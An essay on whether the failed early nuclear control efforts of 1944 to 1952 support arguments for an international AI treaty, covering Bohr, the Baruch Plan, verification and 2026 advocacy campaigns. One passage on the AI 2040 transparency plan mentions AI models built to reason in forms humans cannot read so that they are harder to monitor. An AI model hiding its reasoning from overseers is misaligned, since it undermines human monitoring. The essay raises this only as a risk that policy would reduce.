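# The missed chance for early nuclear control as an argument for AI treaties

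## What the missed opportunity argument claims

The missed opportunity argument is a case for an international treaty on artificial intelligence based on the early history of nuclear weapons. Its proponents hold that governments could have agreed on early control of the atomic bomb but failed to, and that AI is now at a similar point. One proponent is the activist Rufo Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after an American plan of 1946 for an international authority over atomic energy. "That plan failed, and humanity has lived with the consequences ever since," he wrote in a fundraising appeal from late 2025 or early 2026, which ended, "We think the AI equivalent of that moment is now." He wants the United States and China to lead a treaty that would prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

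People well beyond his coalition often compare AI to the bomb, and they draw opposite lessons from the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds such comparisons throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. One example is a 2024 report to the US Congress that recommended racing for advanced AI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the bomb. Kreitner (2026), in *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, observes that many people now compare the warnings of AI company staff to 1940s scientists' appeals for "international control", which then meant placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. Besides a likeness between the two technologies, the missed opportunity argument also depends on the historical claim that international control was possible in the 1940s but did not happen.

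### Three episodes, 1944 to 1952

Advocates point to three episodes. In 1944, before anyone had an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and then Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on controlling atomic energy. Neither took his advice, and Bohr kept appealing for openness until 1950.

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. The proposal drew on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American study that called for an international authority to run all dangerous atomic activities. The financier Bernard Baruch reworked the report into the Baruch Plan, which included punishments that no state could veto. The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, under which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle inspection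 afterwards.

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, American officials had to decide whether to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed building it. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other nations to renounce the weapon too. President Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb despite the committee's opposition.

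Most of the dates below come from Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which examines the early nuclear proposals for lessons about technologies such as AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May to August 1944 | Bohr meets Churchill, then Roosevelt |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki; Japan surrenders |
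| December 1945 | Stalin agrees to a UN commission on atomic energy |
| March 1946 | Oppenheimer and other consultants complete the Acheson-Lilienthal Report |
| June 1946 | Baruch presents his plan; Andrei Gromyko presents the Soviet one days later |
| December 1946 | Ten members of the UN commission vote for the Baruch Plan; the Soviet Union and Poland abstain, in effect a veto |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
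| October 1949 | The General Advisory Committee advises against the superbomb |
| January 1950 | Truman backs a programme to develop it |
| November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen bomb |

Advocates think an agreement would have spared the world the growth and spread of nuclear arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe report that there were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, and that Britain, France and China had all tested their own by 1964.

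### The argument step by step

In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. There was a period before the rival had the weapon.
2. In that period a deal existed that both sides would have accepted.
3. Governments lost it for avoidable reasons.
4. The deal would have lasted.
5. AI is now at a comparable point.
6. Governments should therefore seek a treaty now.

Advocates seldom state all of these. Guerreschi's two sentences supply the failure and the timing, and his readers have to fill in the middle.

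The dates in Premise 1 are correct. The American monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, and some officials had expected it to be short. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. But the premise covers two different situations. In 1944 no country had an atomic bomb, and in October 1949 no country had a superbomb, so an agreement at either time would have been preventive, limiting or banning a technology before anyone had built it. In 1946, when the Baruch Plan was proposed, one country already had the weapon and would have had to give it up under a deal. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, so in this respect the Baruch Plan is the least similar of the three cases, although Guerreschi's coalition is named after it.

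The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, gives a fairly direct version of it, calling the Baruch Plan an "alternative" to the nuclear close calls of later decades. But the group acknowledges that Soviet officials were sceptical of the plan. Since the Soviets turned it down, it was an alternative only if both governments would have agreed to some version of it, so premise 2 is a claim about Soviet wishes as much as American ones.

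Zaidi and Dafoe give reasons to doubt premise 3. They judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. The two governments expected very different things, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 Washington had given up hope of agreement and kept talking for propaganda, while Moscow valued the talks for publicity and for what it could learn about the American programme. If that is right, a more tactful negotiator would not have saved the deal.

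Advocates give premise 4 the least attention, though the planners of 1946 worried about it. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no state would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed. A treaty that broke down after five years would have delayed the arms race. That delay may have been worth a good deal, but missing it is a smaller loss than the one advocates have in mind.

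On premise 5, Zaidi and Dafoe list both similarities and differences between nuclear technology and AI. In the 1940s, as now, people recognised a powerful technology early, many of them feared for human survival, states competed, and the science moved fast. But private companies build AI, whereas governments owned nuclear technology in its first decades. Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger of nuclear weapons, and AI may give no such demonstration before governments have to act. Nuclear weapons also stop adding much strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious plateau. Another difference could make agreement easier now, because Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and that their interests were less directly opposed.

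Hiroshima may also matter less than it seems. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich argues that it is too simple to say the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures believed they could not stop the spread, and governments took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, the International Atomic Energy Agency.

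### Who uses the argument in 2026

A person can reject all the historical premises and still want a treaty, because neither the danger of superintelligence nor the means of policing a ban depends on them. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. Most draft treaties would monitor compute, the chips and computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI, because hardware is easier to find than software. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that one company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, that one company in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them, and that satellites can track the large data centres. The parallel with uranium is limited, because chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and a trained model, once released, can spread in a way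 that has no direct nuclear equivalent, as Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a preventive treaty for AI. Its drafters concede that the treaty would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think a race would be worse. This argument compares present risks, so its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone ever proposed to control the bomb.

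Several of the calls for agreement in 2026 do not rely on the three episodes. Miotti wants an international ban on superintelligence, and his article's nuclear examples are deterrence and non-proliferation. He treats them as a success, saying that people once claimed there was no appetite for non-proliferation either, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. There is some tension between this and the account of the Baruch Plan by ControlAI, which Miotti founded. That account describes the nuclear age as a series of near-disasters that the world need not have risked. Both readings could be true, but only ControlAI's is a missed opportunity argument.

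Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, also calls for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a London defence institute. He recalls the Manhattan Project scientists who calculated, before the first test, whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he mentions the narrow escapes since, but not Bohr, Baruch or the superbomb. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their core request, which Willison (2026) quotes, does not mention any nuclear precedent.

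When Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, considered a verified slowdown, it drew on a much later part of nuclear history, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. In a passage quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company warns that building the equipment and trust for such regimes took decades, and adds, "We don't have that long." The missed opportunity argument is thus one part of the case for an AI treaty, and many advocates leave it out.

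### Three strengths of the historical claim

Those who do appeal to the 1940s can mean quite different things by it:

- (a) An acceptable deal was available. Both governments would have signed some agreement that was within reach.
- (b) A promising option went unexplored. Nobody tried it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.
- (c) Radical proposals received a serious hearing. Officials considered ideas that would normally have struck them as naive.

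Only the claim that an acceptable deal was available establishes premise 2, and supporting it requires evidence about what both governments wanted. If the claim is true, it gives some reason to expect that an AI treaty could succeed. Showing that an option went unexplored is easier, because one government's records can show that its leaders never asked. But this implies less for AI, perhaps that leaders should sound out a rival before they assume it will refuse.

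The claim about a serious hearing has the firmest support. Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals can become official policy, and that a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs both help. But a hearing is weak evidence that a deal was near, because officials can take up a proposal for their own reasons. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, had been a hawk on the bomb, but he realised that it was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December 1945, after that realisation, he adopted a version of a plan by Vannevar Bush that ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses.

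Advocates move between these claims, sometimes without saying so. In his 2024 essay *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi suggested only that people might "draw inspiration from what became politically possible in 1946" and try again with a different way of making treaties. This requires only the claim of a serious hearing. His later line about humanity living with the consequences of failure suggests much more, at least if he means that success was within reach. A finding about one episode also does not carry over to the others. For example, the evidence on Bohr might support the claim of an unexplored option, while the evidence on the Baruch Plan might support only the claim of a hearing.

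### How to test a claim about what might have happened

The failure of the 1946 talks does not prove that they had to fail. History offers no direct counterfactuals, as the philosopher Toby Ord says in a study that Hatz reviews, so we cannot test whether a different negotiator would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly argue that the whole period is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock to decision-makers could have changed the result. They therefore advise studying how officials formed beliefs and responded to information, and putting less weight on the outcome.

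A usable test is to identify the smallest change to events that might have led to agreement, and then ask whether the known aims of both governments would have allowed a different outcome given that change. The change should be small because a big enough one can produce any result. If Stalin had not wanted a bomb, a treaty would have been quite possible, but this does not show whether anyone missed a chance with the real Stalin.

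Truman could have picked someone other than Baruch in the spring of 1946, and that person could have presented the Acheson-Lilienthal Report unaltered. This is a small change to imagine, since it involves only one appointment. It is harder to judge how Soviet leaders would have responded to the softer offer. They continued their bomb programme throughout the talks, which is some evidence that they wanted a weapon whatever Washington proposed. The evidence is not decisive, since a government that doubted it would get a deal would also have kept its programme going, and the Americans continued theirs too.

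If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that early nuclear control failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own, it is harder to show that a small change would have made it succeed. Removing one cause would have left the others in place, and removing them all would not have been a small change.

Historians have also written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and Zaidi and Dafoe give this as their reason for concentrating on the United States. It is therefore easier to find out what the United States failed to offer than what the Soviet Union would have accepted. A historian may be able to show that an option went unexplored without being able to say whether it could have led to a deal.

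## Bohr's appeals for openness and the argument for telling rivals early

Writers on AI cite Bohr mainly as an authority against secrecy. In *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?*, Jogalekar writes that Bohr, Oppenheimer and the physicist Leo Szilard warned that nuclear weapons would spread if the United States sought security through secrecy. Nine states went on to acquire them, which Jogalekar thinks refutes the idea that a country becomes safer by keeping a crucial technology to itself. The Conversation's *Open science to fight big threats like the nuclear bomb* instead applied Bohr's ideas to internet surveillance.

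Less secrecy around AI could mean that governments warn rivals early about dangerous systems, that they share safety research, or that companies develop AI in the open. Supporters of each can quote Bohr, because he asked for more openness over time. In 1944 he wanted Stalin to be approached privately, and by 1950 he was asking every country to open itself to the others.

### What Bohr told Churchill and Roosevelt

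Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the Anglo-American bomb project had advanced. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reprints long passages from the memoranda he wrote in the following years, so readers can follow his reasoning without relying on his later memory of it.

In his memorandum for Roosevelt of 3 July 1944, Bohr argued that the American lead would not last. The project was immense but had proved smaller than one might have expected, and the scientists kept finding easier ways to make the materials and more powerful ways to use them. Other countries would follow in secret, and the permanent danger to everyone might then outweigh any temporary advantage. Bohr thought customary methods of control could not prevent this secret competition. Governments would have to reveal their industrial efforts and military preparations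 to each other, and he could hardly imagine them doing so without a guarantee of common security in return.

Bohr thought the same danger gave governments a reason to cooperate. They had never faced a threat like this one, so they might accept concessions they would normally refuse, and an agreement about the bomb might build enough confidence to settle other quarrels. Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books in December 1964 that Bohr was quite certain the wartime alliance would break down after the war as things then stood.

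That was one reason to act early, while the three powers were still fighting on the same side. Bohr gave another in a second memorandum, of March 1945, where he warned that if the Americans waited until rival programmes were well advanced, their approach might seem "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". He also thought the allies could judge whether the others were sincere only when they discussed what each would concede.

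Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early that year, and the president sent Bohr an encouraging message to take to London. The meeting with Churchill in May went badly. According to Oppenheimer, Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had done nothing to prepare Churchill, the two men bickered, and Bohr could hardly get a word in. Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr in August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

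A few weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. On 19 September they initialled a short memorandum in which they rejected the suggestion that the world be told about the bomb, insisted on the highest secrecy, and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan after careful consideration. They no longer trusted Bohr and wanted him closely watched, and he never managed to reach Roosevelt again.

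Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood the proposal. Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk privately to Stalin. Bohr had not asked them to tell the world, and he expected a public explanation only once the two sides understood each other and the bomb existed.

### Three things Bohr meant by openness

The private talk with Stalin was the smallest of Bohr's requests, and it might not even have required admitting that the project existed. In March 1945 Bohr suggested that the first consultations need only raise a hypothetical question. Physicists everywhere knew in outline that atomic energy was possible, so the Americans could ask each ally what attitude it would take if the prospect became real enough to call for exceptional measures.

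The nearest AI equivalent is modest. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that American officials may do better to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting with China than to discuss technical matters. A government that reports an accident tells its rival something about its systems without sharing the methods behind them.

A second kind of openness is sharing technical knowledge. In the same memorandum of March 1945, Bohr wrote that safety against secret preparations would require universal access to full information about scientific discoveries. He tied this access to an agreement on control and did not suggest giving Moscow the design of a bomb beforehand. Zaidi and Dafoe report that two officials, Bush and Conant, made a similar recommendation on 30 September 1944, eleven days after the Hyde Park meeting. They wanted to share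 the science with all countries and keep only manufacturing and military details secret. Jogalekar's objection to secrecy also concerns this kind of openness, as do proposals to publish AI research.

Bohr's third kind of openness went well beyond weapons. By 1948 the United Nations talks on atomic energy had produced nothing, and he told George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, that the United States should offer immediate mutual openness, with access to information "of any kind desired" about conditions in each country. He hoped Marshall would announce this at the UN General Assembly, but Marshall did not. Bohr then made the case publicly for an "open world" in his open letter of June 1950. AI proposals to let foreign inspectors into data centres would apply only a small part of this idea, since they would open a single industry.

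The open letter also makes it harder to cite Bohr as evidence of a single missed chance. He said the situation in 1944 offered unique possibilities that might be lost through delay. He saw a unique opportunity again in March 1945 and in May 1948, and in 1950, after the Soviet bomb test and Truman's decision on the superbomb, he wrote that "quite unique opportunities" still existed. Bohr may have been right each time that an offer was worth making, but his choice of words is not enough to show that the chance ended in 1944.

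### Whether an approach to Stalin would have mattered

The historian Martin Sherwin argued in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that Roosevelt and Churchill had a real alternative and turned it down. In his reading, Roosevelt knowingly chose a secret monopoly shared with Britain because he expected it to give him leverage over the Soviet Union after the war, and the Hyde Park memorandum recorded that choice. Truman inherited the policy, and nobody approached Moscow while the bomb was unfinished.

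Sherwin and Oppenheimer both regretted the outcome, but their explanations have different implications for the missed opportunity argument. If the two leaders misunderstood Bohr, a small change, such as a proper briefing from Cherwell, might have been enough. If they wanted the monopoly, a clearer presentation would have achieved little, because Bohr would have had to change their aims.

Some of what Oppenheimer reports fits Sherwin's explanation better than Oppenheimer's own. In June 1945 the committee that advised Truman on atomic policy agreed that he should raise the future of atomic energy with Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. The president's own advisers were now recommending something close to what Bohr had actually requested. Churchill still opposed saying anything, as did Byrnes.

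Truman did eventually tell Stalin a little at Potsdam. He walked over without his interpreter, to keep the conversation casual, and mentioned that the United States had a powerful new weapon it was thinking of using against Japan. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck. The Americans and British had agreed to the remark because it would at least spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing.

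Stalin had little to learn from Truman's remark. Soviet agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had been passing him information about the project for years, so an approach in 1944 would not have been news to him either. It could still have been a sign of good faith, since he knew that his allies were hiding the bomb from him and could have chosen to stop. But a leader could mention the bomb without offering anything, as Truman did. That made the remark a weak sign of good faith compared with a costly signal, which is an act that a party unwilling to make a deal would find too expensive or risky to imitate. Bohr's proposal would have been more convincing because it included a discussion of what each side would give up.

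Historians of Soviet policy tend to doubt that even this would have worked. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb. The Soviet programme accelerated after the United States used the bomb on Japan, and a formal warning from Roosevelt a year earlier might have had some of the same effect, a risk that Bohr's admirers seldom mention.

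Though sympathetic, Oppenheimer wrote that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope". But he also reported Bohr's reply that an early offer would have changed the conditions under which Stalin chose. Bohr, with quantum theory in mind, joked about "another experimental arrangement". His reply is a fair answer to anyone who judges what Stalin would have done in 1944 from what he did after years of American secrecy. It also makes the claim impossible to check, because Roosevelt never made such an offer.

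There was also no draft agreement for Stalin to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Bohr's 1944 proposal did not specify stages, verification, arrangements for raw materials, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. His March 1945 memorandum outlined a standing committee of experts and an international organisation that would set conditions for industrial use, but he left the details for later. The episode is therefore good evidence that a promising option went unexplored, but it would take much more evidence to show that both governments would have signed an agreement.

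Oppenheimer had another reason for regret, which doesn't depend on how Stalin would have responded. He thought that if Americans had followed Bohr's advice wisely, they might at least have lost their delusions about how well secrecy worked.

An American government could take Bohr's first step more easily today, but rivals would probably learn less from it. AI is more public and more international than nuclear technology was in the 1940s, as Zaidi and Dafoe observe, and the Chinese government already knows that American companies are building it. Outsiders lack detail, and a rival government would start with less access than METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR evaluator, describes how hard it was for METR to get that detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered its questionnaire about the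 risk of losing control of AI, but their lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, the companies could redact anything, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material.

### What the more closed society had to lose

The open world Bohr proposed in 1948 and 1950 would have been far harder on the Soviet Union than on the United States. He knew this, and wrote that ending the barriers would mean greater changes for countries building new social structures "in temporary seclusion". He asked other nations to help them through it. He was blunter with Marshall, remarking that he hardly needed to explain what it would mean if people could compare social conditions in every country.

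He also told Marshall that the offer would do good even if Moscow refused it, because refusing would amount to admitting that the Soviet leaders lacked confidence in their own cause. That argument may have appealed to officials in Washington, but Soviet leaders could easily have seen the offer as a trap that would either expose their government to unfavourable comparison or leave it to take the blame for rejecting peace.

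Inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack or espionage, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. For Stalin's government, the exposure would have been political as well as military. One sign of this is that the open letter did not appear in Russian for 35 years. In *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, Suvorov (1985) introduced the letter in a Soviet physics journal and called this its first publication in Russian.

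Bohr again answered that the offer might change the government that received it. Oppenheimer writes that Bohr hoped the chance to join a great change in the world would alter the whole character of Soviet policy. That is a lot to expect from a diplomatic offer. A lost chance is plausible if a small change to events could have led to an agreement, but this agreement would have worked only after the Soviet Union had become a different kind of state. Still, the United States never made the offer, so it never tested whether the Soviet Union would refuse.

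### AI 2040 and the publication of all AI research

The most ambitious current proposal for openness in AI comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its recommendation, "Plan A", as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, companies publish their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, listed total research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

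The group's detailed paper on the subject, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, does not cite Bohr, and its proposal is best read as reasoning similar to his rather than an application of it. The paper compares four arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects. These estimates are very rough guesses, and the group says it lacks security expertise.

| Arrangement | Who would see the research | Estimated leak |
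|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; outsiders get edited reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and send nothing out | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable |

The group prefers the first. The public would see nearly all code, algorithms and experiments, but the model weights, the numbers a system learns in training, would stay secured because anyone who copies them has the finished system. Only about one megabyte a second could leave the research data centres, so a thief would need more than eleven days to extract a terabyte, and a public database would record all the data that left.

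Bohr would have recognized part of the reasoning. Secrecy is already imperfect under the filtered arrangement, so the group estimates that publishing everything loses only another 20 percentage points. Publication would also weaken the incentive to race. A company might be tempted to build models that reason in a form humans cannot read, which would make them harder to monitor, but it has less to gain if competitors can see the work and copy it immediately.

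However, Bohr wanted openness to create confidence between governments, while Plan A seeks checks that work without trust. It requires that each of the four arrangements let Washington and Beijing verify their deal. Its main reason for also publishing the research is that outside experts could catch mistakes in regulation, and its second is that companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power. Bohr's experience has little bearing on either reason. It supports mutual inspection, which the less open arrangements would also provide.

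Openness can also make a race worse. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes its author's earlier belief that openness would intensify competition and let someone who cut corners on safety win. Plan A deals with this by having the two governments limit the pace of research, so publishing without those limits might bring the problem back. A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement worried that newly published techniques could make models already in circulation dangerous. Another pointed out that governments could not reverse total transparency once they had tried it. Telling Stalin about the bomb would also have been irreversible, but it would have given away much less.

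The METR evaluator likes the idea but doubts that governments will adopt it, because it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the United States' lead over China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this is the plan's central weakness. China would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to grant. A deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Bohr faced a similar problem in 1944, when he asked the leading side to open talks while it still had a lead to protect.

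### Sharing only what makes a rival safer

Governments have sometimes made a rival's weapons safer by sharing much less than Bohr wanted. The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American officials told the Soviet Union about these locks in the 1960s, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

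In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines when the United States has given this kind of help, using the cases of the Soviet Union, China, Russia and Pakistan. He finds that much depends on how complicated the technology is. The early locks were simple enough that a general description was useful, so officials could pass on the idea without revealing how American weapons worked. Later safety systems were more closely tied to the weapon's design, and a recipient needed practical help from experienced scientists, who might give away secrets. The United States was more willing to take that risk when the two countries' scientists already had a solid working relationship, as with Russia in the 1990s.

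China is the contrasting case. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that nuclear cooperation began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, when the Chinese were eager to learn and the Americans to resume ties that the 1949 revolution had cut. But contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories were still new when accusations of Chinese espionage ended them in the late 1990s. The United States did not share its advanced nuclear weapon locks with China.

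RAND draws a similar lesson for AI, that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. It also warns that helping China with safety could improve its AI capabilities, so it leans towards protocols and incident reports. By Ding's reasoning these are promising subjects, since one side can explain them without revealing how its models work. A method for making a model reliable may be harder to separate from a method for making it more capable.

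The precedent offers limited support for a preventive treaty because all four countries in Ding's study already had nuclear weapons when the question of help arose. His evidence concerns making existing arsenals safer, and the locks did nothing to stop the arms race. The relationships he considers important also have to be maintained. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 to continue their own discussions.

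## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the campaigns for an AI equivalent

Bohr never persuaded the American government to make the Soviet Union an offer on nuclear control. In June 1946 the government proposed the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. Campaigners who want something similar for AI can use the plan as a model, but they also have to explain why it failed.

### The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

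Guerreschi convened the coalition in July 2024 and described it in his *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* as an alliance of non-governmental organisations that states would later join. It launched that December. The founding partners included PauseAI, an AI safety campaign group, and the World Federalist Movement, which had coordinated the non-governmental campaign for the International Criminal Court. The coalition wants a new international organisation with three parts: an agency to set and enforce safety standards, a public laboratory to develop safe AI, and an IT security agency. The laboratory alone would need several hundred billion dollars, according to Guerreschi's funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*.

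In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi calls the failure of 1946 "humanity's greatest missed opportunity" to put relations between states on a peaceful and democratic footing. He writes that the world "nearly created" a powerful nuclear authority, and he blames the voting rules, which let any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council veto a proposal. In his view, a plan that begins by asking all five for permission can't succeed.

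Guerreschi proposes an intergovernmental constituent assembly, in which states would draft a treaty by majority vote. He takes the idea from the making of the American constitution. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a wider convention, which wrote the constitution the following year. It took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although the old rules required all thirteen to agree to any change. Guerreschi would begin with as few as seven varied states and invite the rest afterwards. No state would have a veto, but richer, more populous and more powerful states would get extra votes until poorer countries caught up in literacy and internet access. China and the United States could join only together.

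Some prominent people in AI have suggested the same model, though none of them belongs to the coalition. In his fundraising appeal, Guerreschi quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, who called the Baruch Plan "an important avenue to explore". He also lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Two others on the list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ian Hogarth of the UK's AI Safety Institute, only "referenced" the model, which doesn't mean they endorsed it.

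### From an assembly of states to a campaign aimed at Trump

The coalition at first distrusted a deal between the two leading powers. In January 2025, Guerreschi wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* that nobody could rely on China and the United States to define the treaty, because other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in writing. His emphasis had changed about a year later, when he argued in an appeal for funds that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would not matter unless China and the United States also signed it, so the outcome was "in the hands of two men".

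The coalition considers Xi Jinping easier to persuade than Donald Trump because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, so it has concentrated on Trump. Its 356-page strategy memo profiles people who might influence the president, including JD Vance, Sam Altman, Steve Bannon and Pope Leo XIV. The coalition wants them to present the treaty to Trump as "The Deal of the Century". It also emphasizes the coincidence that Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, the day Trump was born.

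By its own account on the funding site Manifund, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI made more than 85 contacts on an American tour in October 2025, including 23 officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It published an open letter to Trump on 12 May 2026 and held a round table in Washington in September, then replaced it with private consultations. It reports working channels to four of the twelve "power brokers" it has identified. It spends about $7,500 a month and was recently seeking $30,000 for the next ninety days. Its reported contacts are with intermediaries, and it reports no commitment from Trump himself.

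Guerreschi also posted the appeal on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where readers of *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty* raised objections. One argued that a president who has rejected treaties will most likely reject this one. Guerreschi replied that influential people could persuade Trump, even if he agreed for poor reasons such as vanity. Another reader liked the idea and planned to donate, but wondered whether the coalition's members had the connections to persuade powerful people.

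### ControlAI's lessons from 1946 and from SALT

In its August 2024 essay, *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI blames the failure on governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone, whereas Guerreschi blames a voting rule. ControlAI looks for ways to make the sacrifice smaller rather than to outvote those governments. Its example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which the United States and the Soviet Union held from 1969 to 1979.

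The SALT negotiators settled for limits on weapons both countries already had. They also avoided the quarrel over inspectors, because each side could check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. ControlAI thinks the resulting trust made deeper cuts possible in later decades. For AI, it suggests starting with shared technical standards, shared code repositories or outside audits, then moving to stronger commitments. It also wants an international organisation to fund beneficial uses of AI, so that every member has something to lose if the arrangement collapses.

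People linked the Baruch Plan to later arms control talks long before they worried about AI. In 1972, three months after the first SALT agreements, a House subcommittee published Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan*, a Congressional Research Service study. The subcommittee hoped that the lessons of the earlier failure would help negotiators in the next round.

SALT is good evidence that hostile governments can verify an agreement without letting each other's inspectors in. It is weaker evidence for a preventive treaty, since by 1972 both countries had thousands of warheads and could be slightly wrong about the other's total without much danger. ControlAI also describes giving up authority over weapons as "largely symbolic", but for the Soviet government of 1946 it would have meant allowing foreign officials into its mines and atomic plants while the United States still had the only bombs.

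### What the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on atomic policy. The committee turned to five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Oppenheimer was their main physics expert, and they largely followed his lead.

The consultants began by doubting that any inspectorate could police uranium mining and processing if every state were allowed to do it. Nuclear power and bombs both require this work, and much of it is the same for either purpose. Inspectors would have to find small diversions of material inside a large legal industry and guess what the owners intended.

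They proposed that states give up the dangerous work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plants that could yield bomb material, and carry out its own research, including research on weapons. This would make inspection far simpler, because any national mine or processing plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The coalition's proposed AI laboratory resembles this part of the plan because an international body would develop the technology as well as police it.

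States would keep their civilian power stations and research, which the authority would license and supply with "denatured" material that the consultants believed nobody could easily turn into a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such denaturing is not technically possible. Safe activities would therefore have been harder to separate from dangerous ones than the consultants expected, and the plan might not have lasted even if everyone had accepted it.

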